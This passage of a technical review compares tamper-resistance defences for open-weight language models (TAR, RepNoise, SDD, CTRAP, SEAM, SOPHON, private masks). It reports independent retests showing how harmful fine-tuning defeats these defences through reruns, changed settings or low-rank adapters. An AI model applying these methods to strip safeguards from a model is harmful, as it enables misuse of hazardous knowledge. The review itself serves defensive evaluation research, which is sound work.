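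Rosati and colleagues reported that a RepNoise version of Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They noted that high learning rates could break the defense.

### What TAR achieved in its own tests

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked their models with up to 26 fine-tuning configurations and averaged the results. The table gives accuracy in percent. RMU is an earlier unlearning method. The MMLU scores leave out subjects related to the restricted field.

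| Restricted field | WMDP, no defence | WMDP, TAR before attacks | WMDP, TAR after attacks | WMDP, RMU after attacks | MMLU, no defence | MMLU, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 64.9 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 46.0 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 42.2 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

On these averages, TAR resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than RMU. It also lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 10.6 points in subjects unrelated to weapons.

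The version of TAR that protects refusals was much less effective. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts from HarmBench, a standard test set, succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, from 8.1 to 6.3. Tamirisa and colleagues consider the model's abilities "largely preserved", which seems generous for a loss of that size.

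TAR's development also suggests that it resists mainly the attacks used in its training. An early biosecurity model failed against an attack missing from the simulated set, and its WMDP accuracy returned to 63.9%. When the researchers added a short version of that attack to the training, the full version reached only 24.7%. They interpret this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses, but it is also a reason to expect trouble from attacks developers haven't anticipated.

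### TAR and benign fine-tuning

Tamirisa and colleagues tested whether customers could still fine-tune a TAR model. They trained two protected models for 800 steps on economics text and measured accuracy on MMLU's high-school economics questions. The economics accuracy of the model with the biosecurity safeguard rose from 56.7% to 64.2%, and its WMDP accuracy stayed at 24.0%. The economics accuracy of the model with the cybersecurity safeguard rose from 56.8% to 62.2%, and its WMDP accuracy rose slightly, from 26.3% to 27.5%. They conclude that strong tamper resistance can be compatible with benign fine-tuning.

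That conclusion is plausible for economics, but the experiment has no unprotected model for comparison, so we can't calculate how much of the benefit of customization survived. The biosecurity model kept all of it if the same training would have added 7.5 points to the original model, but only half if it would have added 15. TAR had also already lowered the biosecurity model's accuracy across MMLU by more than 12 points, so some of the gain from training on economics text may be knowledge the model had before TAR.

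The learning rate in this test was $2 \times 10^{-6}$, a tenth of what several of the attacks used. A lower learning rate does less damage to the safeguard and is also less likely to be hindered by whatever makes the model hard to attack. A customer who needs a higher rate to teach the model something harder might get worse results.

The test also used economics, a subject far from biosecurity. To build the biosecurity safeguard, Tamirisa and colleagues took biology text from a general training collection, labelled the passages about cellular biology as the material to forget, and added a general biology dataset. The simulated attacks then trained the model on this material. TAR therefore trains the model to resist the customization that a cell biologist would want for ordinary work.

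### Retesting the claims

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) repeated the original tests of RepNoise and TAR on the models released with those methods. At that time, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that TAR resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps from 28 simulated adversaries. Their revised paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

The smallest change was to add randomness to the attacks. The original RepNoise code presented the training examples in a fixed order, so each attack gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The published figures fell within the range they got, but at two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended one after the same attack. They also reran three attacks from the original TAR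 paper, where two had reportedly had no effect and one had raised WMDP biosecurity accuracy to about 45%. Over five runs, each attack's highest accuracy was above 60%, close to the model's accuracy before it was restricted.

Since an attacker can keep trying, the best of five runs matters more here than the average.

Other details of the test also affected the results. When Qi and colleagues replaced the custom training code with a widely used library, the attacks became more reliable, and a model defended with RepNoise was no safer from them than an undefended one. A slight change to the training settings, which the TAR paper hadn't covered, made an attack that had sometimes failed succeed consistently. They also found errors in the RepNoise evaluation, including that 75.3% of the test questions also appeared in the data Rosati and colleagues used to train the defence and to attack it.

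The prompt format and scoring method could also change the result. An early TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP when the software took its answers from the probabilities of the letters A to D. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's normal chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full replies, the model scored above 45% without any fine-tuning. A later TAR model didn't have this weakness, but it was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

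Tamirisa and colleagues averaged their results across 28 adversaries, which hid another failure. They had found that attacks using low-rank adapters largely defeated TAR, but only 2 of the 28 adversaries used adapters. Suppose 26 attacks leave accuracy at 28% and two raise it to 65%. The average is 30.6%, which looks like a strong defence, but anyone who uses one of those two attacks can recover the knowledge. Qi and colleagues compare a sound claim about a defence to a safe's burglary rating, which states the tools and time a burglar is assumed to have.

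Their findings also suggest that neither method removes information. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples largely restored its tendency to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning the TAR model only on text its makers had set aside as harmless largely restored its score on WMDP. Since the training data didn't contain the hazardous material, the model must have retained most of it.

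What TAR did do was make the start of training unstable. Qi and colleagues plotted the error during two of the original attacks and saw it jump in the first few steps, when the gradients were extremely large. They suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model badly enough for some attacks to fail. This is much like the behaviour that Tamirisa and colleagues had seen with the error-maximizing loss and had switched to entropy to avoid. When Qi and colleagues kept the early steps small enough to prevent the jump, the error fell smoothly towards zero. (SpecDef, a later defence, makes slow or unstable training its explicit aim by changing the curvature of the loss.)

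### TamperBench

Two failed defences are a small sample, but a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, which Hossain and colleagues cite, suggests a general pattern. Papers on tampering defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but independent testers have found that the best defences last only several hundred.

TAMPERBENCH, the stress test by Hossain and colleagues, applies the same nine attacks to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with up to 8 billion parameters. Five of the models are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. Two of the attacks train the model on harmless data, as an ordinary customer would, six train it on harmful data, and one disturbs its activations without changing its weights. The researchers searched through 40 configurations for each pairing of model and attack, for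 a total of 7,560 trials.

The researchers scored the results with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests. They kept the highest score among configurations in which the model lost no more than 10% of its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. This limit excludes models that comply but are too impaired to be much help to a criminal. Without it, one attack on Qwen3-8B produced a very compliant model whose MMLU-Pro accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%.

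Even with the limit, the worst attack on every model scored above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Smaller trials with bigger models gave no sign that size helps a model withstand attacks. Under one harmful fine-tuning attack, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

The published defences barely changed the result. CRL, which trains a model to separate its activations for harmful and harmless requests, had a worst score of 0.87, against 0.88 for the undefended Llama model. TAR did best, with a worst score about 0.12 lower, but before any attack its MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 0.18, against about 0.45 for the undefended model. Formatting caused part of this gap. The TAR model didn't give the letter that the question asked for in 22% of its responses, and a grader that read the responses in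 full raised its accuracy to 0.24. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 points of the loss to formatting, though their regrading recovered only about 6, and by either figure most of the loss had another cause.

The 10% limit is also measured from each model's own starting point. A tampered TAR model could pass it with an accuracy of about 0.16, so its harmfulness score overstates how useful it would be to an attacker. This low accuracy gives some protection against misuse, but it makes the model worse for everyone.

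Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, using the settings from the original papers:

| Defence | Average score after malicious attacks | MMLU-Pro before attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Within 0.04 of the undefended model on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B | Not the main problem |
| TAR | 0.79 instead of 0.85 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no effect on the other two | Not reported as a collapse in this run |
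| CTRL, T-Vaccine | Still 0.70 or more | Down from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09 on the Llama models |

The losses in the last row don't all come from the defences themselves. CTRL works by rewriting the training data, and when Hossain and colleagues trained a Llama model on the same mixture without the rewriting, its accuracy collapsed as well. Milder damage was common too. With its original settings, Booster took 14 points off the MMLU-Pro accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. (SDD belongs to a different family of defences, which are supposed to make a model lose its general abilities when someone fine-tunes it on harmful data.)

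### What customers and attackers lose

A TAR model has lost general ability before the customer does any fine-tuning, between 7.5 and 12.6 points on MMLU and more on harder questions. Fine-tuning may restore ability in the subject the customer trains it on, as it did with economics, but there is no reason to expect it to restore other subjects. An insurer who wants a model to sort letters might not notice the loss, but one who wants it to reason about unusual claims probably would.

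Customers can also run into the instability that stopped some of the attacks, because the large early gradients may appear whatever the data is about. This is an inference, since the economics runs used a low learning rate. Customers in biology face the greatest risk, because the later TAR model was already oversensitive to their questions before any fine-tuning and their training data resembles the simulated attacks.

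The attacker loses much less than customers do. In the tests by Qi and colleagues, attackers got past TAR or RepNoise by repeating the run a few times or slightly changing the settings. An unskilled attacker who tries only once might fail, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that such defences may make attacks harder in some cases. But an attacker has to succeed only once and can then share the result, while every customer gets a less capable model.

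### Weaker attacks and accidental damage

Several of these defences have a more modest purpose than stopping a determined attacker, and Hossain and colleagues tested two of them against an attack limited to 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. The two were Booster, which trains a model to learn less from each step on harmful data, and the T-Vaccine team's version of TAR. For each defence, they searched for the settings that best withstood the attack.

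For Booster on Qwen3-8B, the search lowered the StrongREJECT score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. On the Llama-3-8B base model the score fell only from 0.56 to 0.41, and for the TAR version on Llama-3-8B-Instruct it fell from 0.39 to 0.22. In five of six cases, the tuned defence also reduced the model's ability less than the default settings did. Booster's loss on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, shrank from 14 points to 8. Against the full-strength attack, every version still scored 0.82 or more.

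The weak attack resembles fine-tuning by a customer whose file contains a few bad examples, so these results are more relevant to the accidental setting than to the adversarial one. The CRL results are similar. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the CRL model averaged 0.26 on StrongREJECT, against 0.35 for the undefended model, although the two were equal after malicious attacks. A developer could reasonably use such a defence to reduce accidents among honest users, provided it doesn't burden them much.

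It is still unclear whether legitimate customization survives training against harmful fine-tuning, because Hossain and colleagues measured the loss of general ability, not retained customization. A defence that makes a model learn less from each harmful training step might also make it learn less from each useful one.

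## Models that lose their abilities when fine-tuned on harmful data

TAR and RepNoise aim to leave an attacker with a model that works but won't learn anything harmful. A more drastic kind of defence makes harmful fine-tuning ruin the model, while fine-tuning on harmless data works as usual. Of all the protections, these are most directly claimed to let a developer separate legitimate from harmful fine-tuning.

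### Self-destructing models

The idea began with a milder aim. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, wanted to make a model so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker would do just as well starting from random weights. Their method simulates a short attack, as TAR later did, and then adjusts the original weights to minimize

$$L_{\text{desired}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_{\text{harmful}}^{(k)}$$

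where $L_{\text{harmful}}^{(k)}$ is the attacker's error after $k$ steps. They tested it on a very small version of BERT, an early language model, with a set of professional biographies. The desired task was to identify the person's profession and the harmful one was to identify their gender, after the researchers had replaced all pronouns with "they". Attackers who searched through 50 fine-tuning configurations did about as well with the protected model as with a random one.

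The protected model also learned to identify professions from fewer examples than the original, but its protective training had included that task. Henderson and colleagues left to future work whether such a model can still be fine-tuned for other desired tasks. They assumed that the developer knows the harmful task in advance and has data for it. The later methods also need a sample of harmful data.

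### SDD: unrelated answers to harmful requests

In *SDD* (Self-Degraded Defense), Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) train a model to respond to harmful requests with good answers to unrelated questions. Their 8,000 training pairs match harmful instructions with random responses from public collections, so a request for help with cyberbullying might get a short biography of J. K. Rowling. If a response is too close in meaning to the request, the software picks another.

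An attacker who fine-tunes this model has to make harmful answers more probable than its current answers. Chen and colleagues argue that because the current answers are fluent and helpful, making them less probable should damage the model's ability to write anything fluent and helpful.

The argument has a gap, because the attacker can make the biography a less probable reply to a harmful request without making the model worse at writing biographies on request. The accompanying theorem shows only that harmful fine-tuning can lower general ability under some conditions, in a much simplified model of a network. The case for SDD therefore depends on measurements, given here as percentages of correct answers on MMLU and on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science.

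| Model | Test | Undefended, no fine-tuning | SDD, no fine-tuning | SDD, benign fine-tuning | SDD, harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | MMLU | 38.9 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 25.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | OpenBookQA | 31.4 | 31.8 | 32.6 | 13.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | MMLU | 46.4 | 47.0 | 49.1 | 29.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | OpenBookQA | 33.4 | 33.0 | 35.0 | 13.8 |

Harmful fine-tuning ruined these models, lowering their MMLU scores almost to the level of random guessing. Chen and colleagues conclude that users with harmless data will notice no adverse effects, but they don't report how the undefended models score after the same benign fine-tuning, so we can't calculate how much customization the defended models retain. The benign data was ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and neither test measures what a model would learn from it.

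All of these figures come from SDD's own developers. Hossain and colleagues point out that independent testers often find tampering defences much weaker than first reported.

### CTRAP: collapse one step away

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, train models directly to lose their general abilities when fine-tuned on harmful data. They had found that models treated with RepNoise and another unlearning method relearned harmful behaviour within about 400 fine-tuning steps, which they attribute to the general abilities that unlearning leaves intact.

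They define collapse as producing the same token, such as "error", whatever the prompt. The collapse loss is the usual prediction error, computed as if this token were always the right answer. CTRAP then minimizes

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big)$$

The first term is ordinary safety training, which keeps the model useful at its present weights $\theta$. The expression in brackets gives the weights after one simulated harmful fine-tuning step of size $\alpha$. The second term therefore favours weights from which such a step moves the model towards outputting "error error error". CTRAP simulates only one step, while TAR simulates 64, but CTRAP requires the attacked copy to fail at ordinary conversation as well as on hazardous text.

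After Gemma-2-9B was fine-tuned on 500 harmful examples, a moderation model flagged 65.5% of the undefended model's responses and 11.3% of the protected model's. In a plot meant to show the trap at work, Yi and colleagues report that the collapse loss rises during harmful fine-tuning. This is puzzling, because by their formula the loss should fall as the model collapses. A sample response consisting mostly of the word "error" is clearer evidence of the collapse.

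CTRAP is designed for a fine-tuning service where the provider chooses the training settings. That control makes it easier for the trap to work, but the trap still needed careful tuning. The harmful score rose from 2.2% at the chosen simulated step size to 12.2% at a tenth of that size and 10.8% at five times that size.

Safety training with CTRAP takes about 3.5 times as much GPU memory-time (memory used multiplied by duration) and 2.8 times as much clock time as standard safety training, because each step requires three gradients. The provider does this training once, and customers' fine-tuning runs use no more compute than before. *Antibody* (2026), a competing defence, describes CTRAP as sacrificing general utility to guard against harmful fine-tuning. It trains the model so that harmful examples count for less during fine-tuning, rather than making the model collapse.

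### SEAM: tying the harmful gradient to the benign one

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, use the gradient similarity that other researchers use to detect harmful data, but they change the model until the similarity takes the value they want. Their method, SEAM, computes one gradient $g_a$ on harmful examples and another, $g_b$, on ordinary Alpaca examples. It then adds the cosine between them to the training loss:

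$$L_{\text{sd}} = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

Minimizing the cosine similarity between the gradients on harmful and ordinary data pushes them toward opposite directions, so a small step that lowers the error on harmful data raises it on ordinary data. Suppose both gradients have length 2, their cosine is −0.5 and the learning rate is 0.01. One harmful step then lowers the harmful error by about 0.04 and raises the ordinary error by about 0.02. An attacker who keeps training on harmful data ends up with a model that can do very little.

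The full objective has two more parts:

$$L = L_{\text{ul}} + \alpha L_{\text{up}} + \beta L_{\text{sd}}$$

$L_{\text{ul}}$ raises the error on harmful examples, so the attacker has to take more steps and does more damage to the model. $L_{\text{up}}$ trains the model to refuse. When Wang and colleagues removed the cosine term, harmful fine-tuning left general ability largely intact, so the collapse comes from the link that term creates between the gradients.

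To minimize a cosine between gradients, the software needs to know the curvature, and for billions of weights the full table of it is far too large to compute. SEAM estimates only the part it needs, by comparing gradients at two nearby points:

$$H v \approx \frac{g(\theta + \epsilon v) - g(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

Here $H$ is the curvature, $v$ is the direction of interest, and $\epsilon$ is a small number, set to 0.001 in the experiments. Even with this shortcut, the cosine term roughly triples SEAM's training time.

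Wang and colleagues attacked a protected Llama-2-7B by fine-tuning it on harmful data at five learning rates. The model averaged about 51 on four general tests before the attacks, 47.9 after the mildest attack, and 26.6 after the harshest, which is close to the score from guessing. Its harmfulness score, a classifier's rating from 0 to 100, never averaged above 5.5, while the undefended model's was between 47 and 80. Fine-tuning a collapsed model for fifty passes over 10,000 harmless examples did not restore its abilities.

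The SEAM evaluation counts a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10 while its general score stays above 30. No attack on Llama-2-7B achieved both in the main comparison, but two attacks on newer models did. A Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters reached 17.5 on harmfulness with a general score of 40.4, and one with 8 billion reached 12.6 and 35.5. The undefended versions reached about 78 on harmfulness under the same attacks, so SEAM still helped a great deal. But anyone who ruins an open-weight model can download it again, so a collapse wastes only one training run, and the defence has to hold at every setting the attacker might try. Two 2026 evaluations, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* and *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, also found that people can misuse models with defences of this kind without any training.

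### Benign fine-tuning with and without the trap

The table gives accuracy in percent after benign fine-tuning on three tasks: judging whether film reviews are positive (SST2), sorting news stories into four topics (AG News) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The papers don't report accuracy before fine-tuning, so the last column estimates retained customization by assuming that both models started at chance accuracy on SST2 and AG News and at zero on GSM8K.

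| Defence and model | Task | Undefended | Protected | Estimated retained customization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM, Llama-2-7B | Reviews | 94.0 | 94.4 | 1.01 |
| SEAM, Llama-2-7B | News | 90.0 | 89.7 | 1.00 |
| SEAM, Llama-2-7B | Mathematics | 18.8 | 17.3 | 0.92 |
| CTRAP, Llama-2-7B | Reviews | 92.7 | 92.3 | 0.99 |
| CTRAP, Llama-2-7B | News | 85.9 | 85.9 | 1.00 |
| CTRAP, Llama-2-7B | Mathematics | 10.9 | 10.8 | 0.99 |
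| CTRAP, Qwen2-7B | Reviews | 92.4 | 94.5 | 1.05 |
| CTRAP, Qwen2-7B | News | 84.2 | 82.4 | 0.97 |
| CTRAP, Qwen2-7B | Mathematics | 60.5 | 57.5 | 0.95 |
| CTRAP, Gemma-2-9B | Reviews | 94.0 | 94.2 | 1.00 |
| CTRAP, Gemma-2-9B | News | 86.6 | 86.5 | 1.00 |
| CTRAP, Gemma-2-9B | Mathematics | 50.7 | 53.8 | 1.06 |

These results are good, and much of the variation is probably noise, since the protected model finished ahead in four of the twelve comparisons. But the assumption about the starting point overstates retained customization for any defence that finished behind. If Qwen2-7B could already solve half the mathematics problems before fine-tuning, the undefended model gained 10.5 points and the protected one 7.5, so retained customization was 0.71 instead of 0.95.

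SEAM's benign results also come from Llama-2-7B, whose average general score it lowered by only 0.8 points before any fine-tuning, from 51.6 to 50.8. It lowered the score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by 6.3 points, from 61.5 to 55.2. Customers of the Llama 3 model would start with a weaker model, though the loss would be smaller than with TAR.

### When legitimate data trips the trap

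CTRAP and SEAM make a model lose its abilities when fine-tuning changes its weights in roughly the direction that harmful examples would push them, whoever supplies the data. Customers such as poison centres and malware analysts are therefore most at risk, and they would also lose most to gradient projection.

The mathematics of SEAM suggests that the damage would come gradually. Suppose a customer's gradient is a mixture of the two directions, with an amount $x$ along the ordinary one and $y$ along the harmful one, and that the cosine between the two directions is $-c$. Each step then improves general ability in proportion to

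$$x - c\,y$$

With $c = 0.5$, $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$, the result is 0.75, so the customer keeps three quarters of the benefit. General ability falls only when the harmful part is more than twice the size of the ordinary part.

Wang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into the Alpaca dataset. Even when a fifth of the data was harmful, the model protected by SEAM had a general score of 50.8, compared with 51.5 after training on clean data. Its harmfulness score was 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the undefended model. SEAM therefore poses little risk to an honest customer with a few bad examples in a large file.

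Wang and colleagues built one version of SEAM from seven categories of harmful content and attacked it with data from seven others, and the model still collapsed. This is good for security, but it means that data outside the topics used to build the protection can trigger it. A legitimate file from a sensitive field may therefore trigger it too if the whole file resembles harmful data.

SEAM is the only one of the three that its developers tested on anything like medical or legal data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned protected and undefended versions of Llama-2-7B on groups of MMLU exam questions and measured accuracy on held-out questions. The protected model scored 51.8% in medicine, against 51.2% for the undefended one, and 53.5% against 52.8% in law and politics, so this fine-tuning did not make it lose its abilities. The medical group covered subjects such as anatomy and clinical knowledge,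 on which ordinary models answer questions freely, and the groups left out MMLU's virology and computer security questions. The benign tests for CTRAP used the three tasks in the table, and those for SDD used general conversation.

Wang and colleagues came closest to the hard case when they fine-tuned on 2,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of requests that sound dangerous but are harmless. The protected model's general ability score rose from 50.8 to 52.4. On a separate test, the share of safe requests it wrongly refused fell from 16% to 8%, while the undefended model's share fell from 24% to 14%. Because both models were scored before and after fine-tuning, retained customization can be calculated here without guessing at a starting point. The protected model improved by 8 percentage points and the undefended model by 10, which gives 8/10 = 0.8, although the protected model still wrongly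 refused fewer requests at the end.

This test couldn't have revealed much about false triggering, though, because it used low-rank adapters. In SEAM's attack experiments, training ordinary adapters on openly harmful data barely triggered the loss of abilities, lowering the general score only to about 48, so harmless data is unlikely to trigger it. A convincing test would use full fine-tuning on toxicology or malware analysis and report general ability afterwards.

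If a customer's legitimate fine-tuning did trigger the collapse, the customer might not recognize the cause, because a collapsed model looks much like one trained with a bad learning rate or a faulty dataset. More training won't repair it. The customer could start again from the original weights with gentler settings, as an attacker could, but the model would collapse again if the data was the cause.

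## Models built so that fine-tuning gains little

A model could frustrate an attacker without collapsing if it worked normally as released but failed to improve when fine-tuned. In 2024 researchers attempted this for individual tasks that a developer wants to forbid. In 2026 another group attempted it for every task at once, with a secret that would let approved customers still fine-tune the model.

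### SOPHON: forbidding one task

In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) wanted a protected image model to stay good at its original task but, like Henderson and colleagues' self-destructing models, to give an attacker no advantage over training a new model from scratch for a restricted task.

SOPHON simulates attacks much as TAR does. Each simulated attack trains the model on the restricted task for 50 steps, with a learning rate and batch size drawn at random from a wide range. SOPHON then adjusts the original weights to make such attacks less effective, and briefly trains the model on its original task to repair the damage. It repeats this cycle 800 times.

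Training a model to fail can easily become unstable. Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability $p$. The ordinary error is $-\log p$, and its gradient at the model's output has size $1-p$, so pushing the error up produces stronger and stronger pushes as $p$ falls. Deng and colleagues instead minimize

$$-\log(1-p)$$

whose gradient has size $p$. At $p = 0.1$ the push is 0.1 instead of 0.9, and it fades as the model gets worse at the restricted task. A second version of the loss needs no labels and trains the model to give every label the same probability.

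The choice between these losses matters to legitimate users. When face photographs are labelled by race, the first loss should suppress only racial classification and could leave other uses of the photographs unaffected. The second suppresses every classification task on such photographs, including checking whether the eyes are open in a passport picture. Deng and colleagues describe this difference but don't measure it.

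The main classifier in the SOPHON experiments recognized ten simple kinds of object, and the restricted task was CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. After 20 passes over the CIFAR-10 training data, the unprotected model scored 84.8%, a model trained from scratch 62.7% and the SOPHON-protected model 15.2%. Guessing would score 10%. On four other restricted tasks, the protected model scored between 8.8% and 19.6%. Protection also lowered accuracy on the original task from 99.6% to 96.2%, so the model made about nine times as many mistakes.

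Deng and colleagues also protected an image generator against learning to produce faces. Its error on face images was still 0.705 after 20 training passes. A new model reached 0.479 after 20 passes, and the unprotected generator reached 0.457 after one.

The protection weakened with longer training. With other standard training settings and 50 passes instead of 20, two protected classifiers reached 75.6% and 78.8%, better than training from scratch. Deng and colleagues estimate that this took ten times the effort, which may deter some people. But *A Few Steps Further* (2026) points out that an attacker chooses the training budget after the developer has released the model. SOPHON is also supposed to trap the model in a poor local optimum, a point from which every small step makes things worse. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026)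 argue on theoretical grounds that such traps are rare in deep networks, hard to find, and escapable where they exist.

### Testing SOPHON independently

Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, tested SOPHON alongside four related methods and got much worse results. Their main attack experiments used two image datasets with the same ten classes. The methods were meant to preserve accuracy on the first and restrict it on the second. SOPHON cut accuracy on the first from 88.2% to 69.5%. Fine-tuning on the second then raised accuracy there from 24.8% to 72.9%, even though the attackers had only a tenth of the training data.

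The extra damage may come from the similarity of the two collections. If the permitted and forbidden tasks rely on the same skills, suppressing one is likely to harm the other. The size of the network probably isn't the cause, because SOPHON lowered the performance of a network from the same family by only 4.2 points in the original tests. Across all nine groups of datasets, SOPHON lowered performance on the permitted task by an average of 8.6 points.

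Honest users could recover much of this loss. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned the whole SOPHON model on a tenth of the original data, accuracy on the permitted collection rose to 83.4%, while accuracy on the restricted one rose only to 32.2%. Neither paper reports fine-tuning a protected model for a new task that the developer would allow, so it is unknown how well such a model can still be customized.

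Later work addresses the problem in language models. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) reports that a protected version of Qwen3.5-2B could still learn from economics text. After that benign training and ten passes of an attack, the model scored 5.1% on a measure of how much forbidden material it had acquired, against 6.5% for an undefended model. Ordinary customization didn't erase the protection, but the remaining advantage was small, at 1.4 points.

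Like the developer of a self-destructing model, a SOPHON developer has to know the forbidden task in advance and have examples of it. Deng and colleagues assume that the developer can draw on "well-recognized unethical applications". That assumption holds for generating fake faces, but not for misuses nobody has thought of.

### Private Mask Pre-Training

*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to know the task with a method called Private Mask Pre-Training, which the developer applies when first training the model. The method builds on earlier findings that large networks contain smaller subnetworks that can learn about as well on their own, and that a developer can identify one early in training.

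The developer starts with random weights and trains the model normally for a warm-up of 500 steps. At each step, the software ranks the weights by gradient size and marks the top 70%. It records them in a mask, a list with a one for each marked weight and a zero for each of the others. The software measures the overlap between successive masks by dividing the number of weights that both mark by the number that at least one marks. If two masks each mark seven of ten weights and share six, they mark eight in total, so the overlap is 6/8 = 0.75. The developer keeps the first mask whose overlap stays at 0.99 or more for five steps.

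The rest of pre-training updates only the marked weights. Writing $\theta_M$ for those and $\theta_{\bar M}$ for the others, each step is

$$\theta_M \leftarrow \theta_M - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_M} L(\theta_M + \theta_{\bar M}), \qquad \theta_{\bar M} \leftarrow \theta_{\bar M}$$

The model still computes with all its weights, but 30% of them (about 330 million in a model with 1.1 billion) keep their starting values.

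Finally, the developer publishes all the weights and keeps the mask secret. Anyone can run the model, but people who fine-tune it in the usual way change both kinds of weight, because they can't tell the two apart.

### Why fine-tuning without the mask should go wrong

By the end of pre-training, the marked weights have settled where small changes hardly affect the error. Nobody has optimized the others, and Wang, Li and colleagues assume that the error curves steeply upwards when those weights move. Suppose a fine-tuning step subtracts $\eta g$ from the weights. Its effect on the pre-training error is approximately

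$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta - \eta g) \approx L_{\text{pre}}(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{pre}}\cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^\top H g$$

where $H$ is the curvature. A step of length 0.01 in a direction with curvature 2 adds only ½ × 2 × 0.01² = 0.0001 through the last term. In a direction with curvature 200, it adds 0.01. A customer without the mask keeps paying this penalty, and it cancels part of what the model learns.

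In a plot by Wang, Li and colleagues, the error barely changes when the marked weights move in a random direction but rises steeply when all the weights do. This supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, because fine-tuning doesn't move weights at random.

The theory has a bigger weakness in the middle term. Wang, Li and colleagues state as a proposition that a sufficiently small step without the mask raises the expected pre-training error. Halving the step size halves the middle term but quarters the last one, so for very small steps the middle term determines whether the error rises. They acknowledge in their proof sketch that this term has "no guaranteed sign". Since nobody has trained the frozen weights, some changes to them should reduce the error. The proposition therefore needs a further assumption about the middle term.

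It also concerns error on pre-training text, whereas a customer wants lower error on a particular task. A model can get worse at predicting general text while it learns to sort insurance letters.

The link between curvature and speed is better supported. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues explain that higher curvature forces smaller training steps, and therefore more of them. (Their method, SpecDef, deliberately raises curvature, as the next section explains.) This would make learning slower, but it doesn't imply a limit on what a patient customer or attacker can eventually teach the model.

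### How much customization survives

Wang, Li and colleagues trained a model with the architecture of TinyLlama, a small language model with 1.1 billion weights, once normally and once with a private mask, then fine-tuned both versions on GLUE tasks. The table gives scores in percent for full fine-tuning without the mask, and the retained customization calculated from those scores.

| Task | Unprotected, before | Unprotected, after | Protected, before | Protected, after | Retained customization |
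|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are two questions duplicates? (QQP) | 36.84 | 86.51 | 38.66 | 78.20 | 0.80 |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 50.69 | 83.14 | 50.80 | 76.03 | 0.78 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 36.77 | 71.17 | 32.81 | 59.52 | 0.78 |
| Does a passage answer a question? (QNLI) | 50.58 | 79.37 | 50.72 | 63.75 | 0.45 |
| How similar are two sentences? (STS-B) | 16.13 | 32.47 | 16.53 | 22.43 | 0.36 |

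On film reviews, fine-tuning raised the protected model's score from 50.80 to 76.03, a gain of 25.23 points, and the unprotected model's from 50.69 to 83.14, a gain of 32.45. The protected model therefore kept about 78% of the benefit. On QNLI the gains were 13.03 and 28.79 points, so it kept about 45%. If an insurer could fine-tune an unprotected model from 50% to 90% accuracy at sorting letters, a protected one would reach about 81% at the first rate and 68% at the second.

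The table leaves out tasks on which the two models started far apart or the unprotected one barely improved. On one of these, a small test of whether a text implies a statement, the protected model's score fell with training from 53.79% to 46.57%. Low-rank adapters didn't help customers either, keeping about 71% of the gain on film reviews and 42% on QNLI.

The model keeps nearly four fifths of its gain on three of the five tasks above, so Wang, Li and colleagues go too far in describing the losses as "a general failure of effective adaptation". The losses do look fairly persistent, since raising the learning rate or training for more passes didn't remove them within the ranges tested. They also depend on which weights are frozen, and fine-tuning worked better on most tasks when the researchers froze a random 30% instead.

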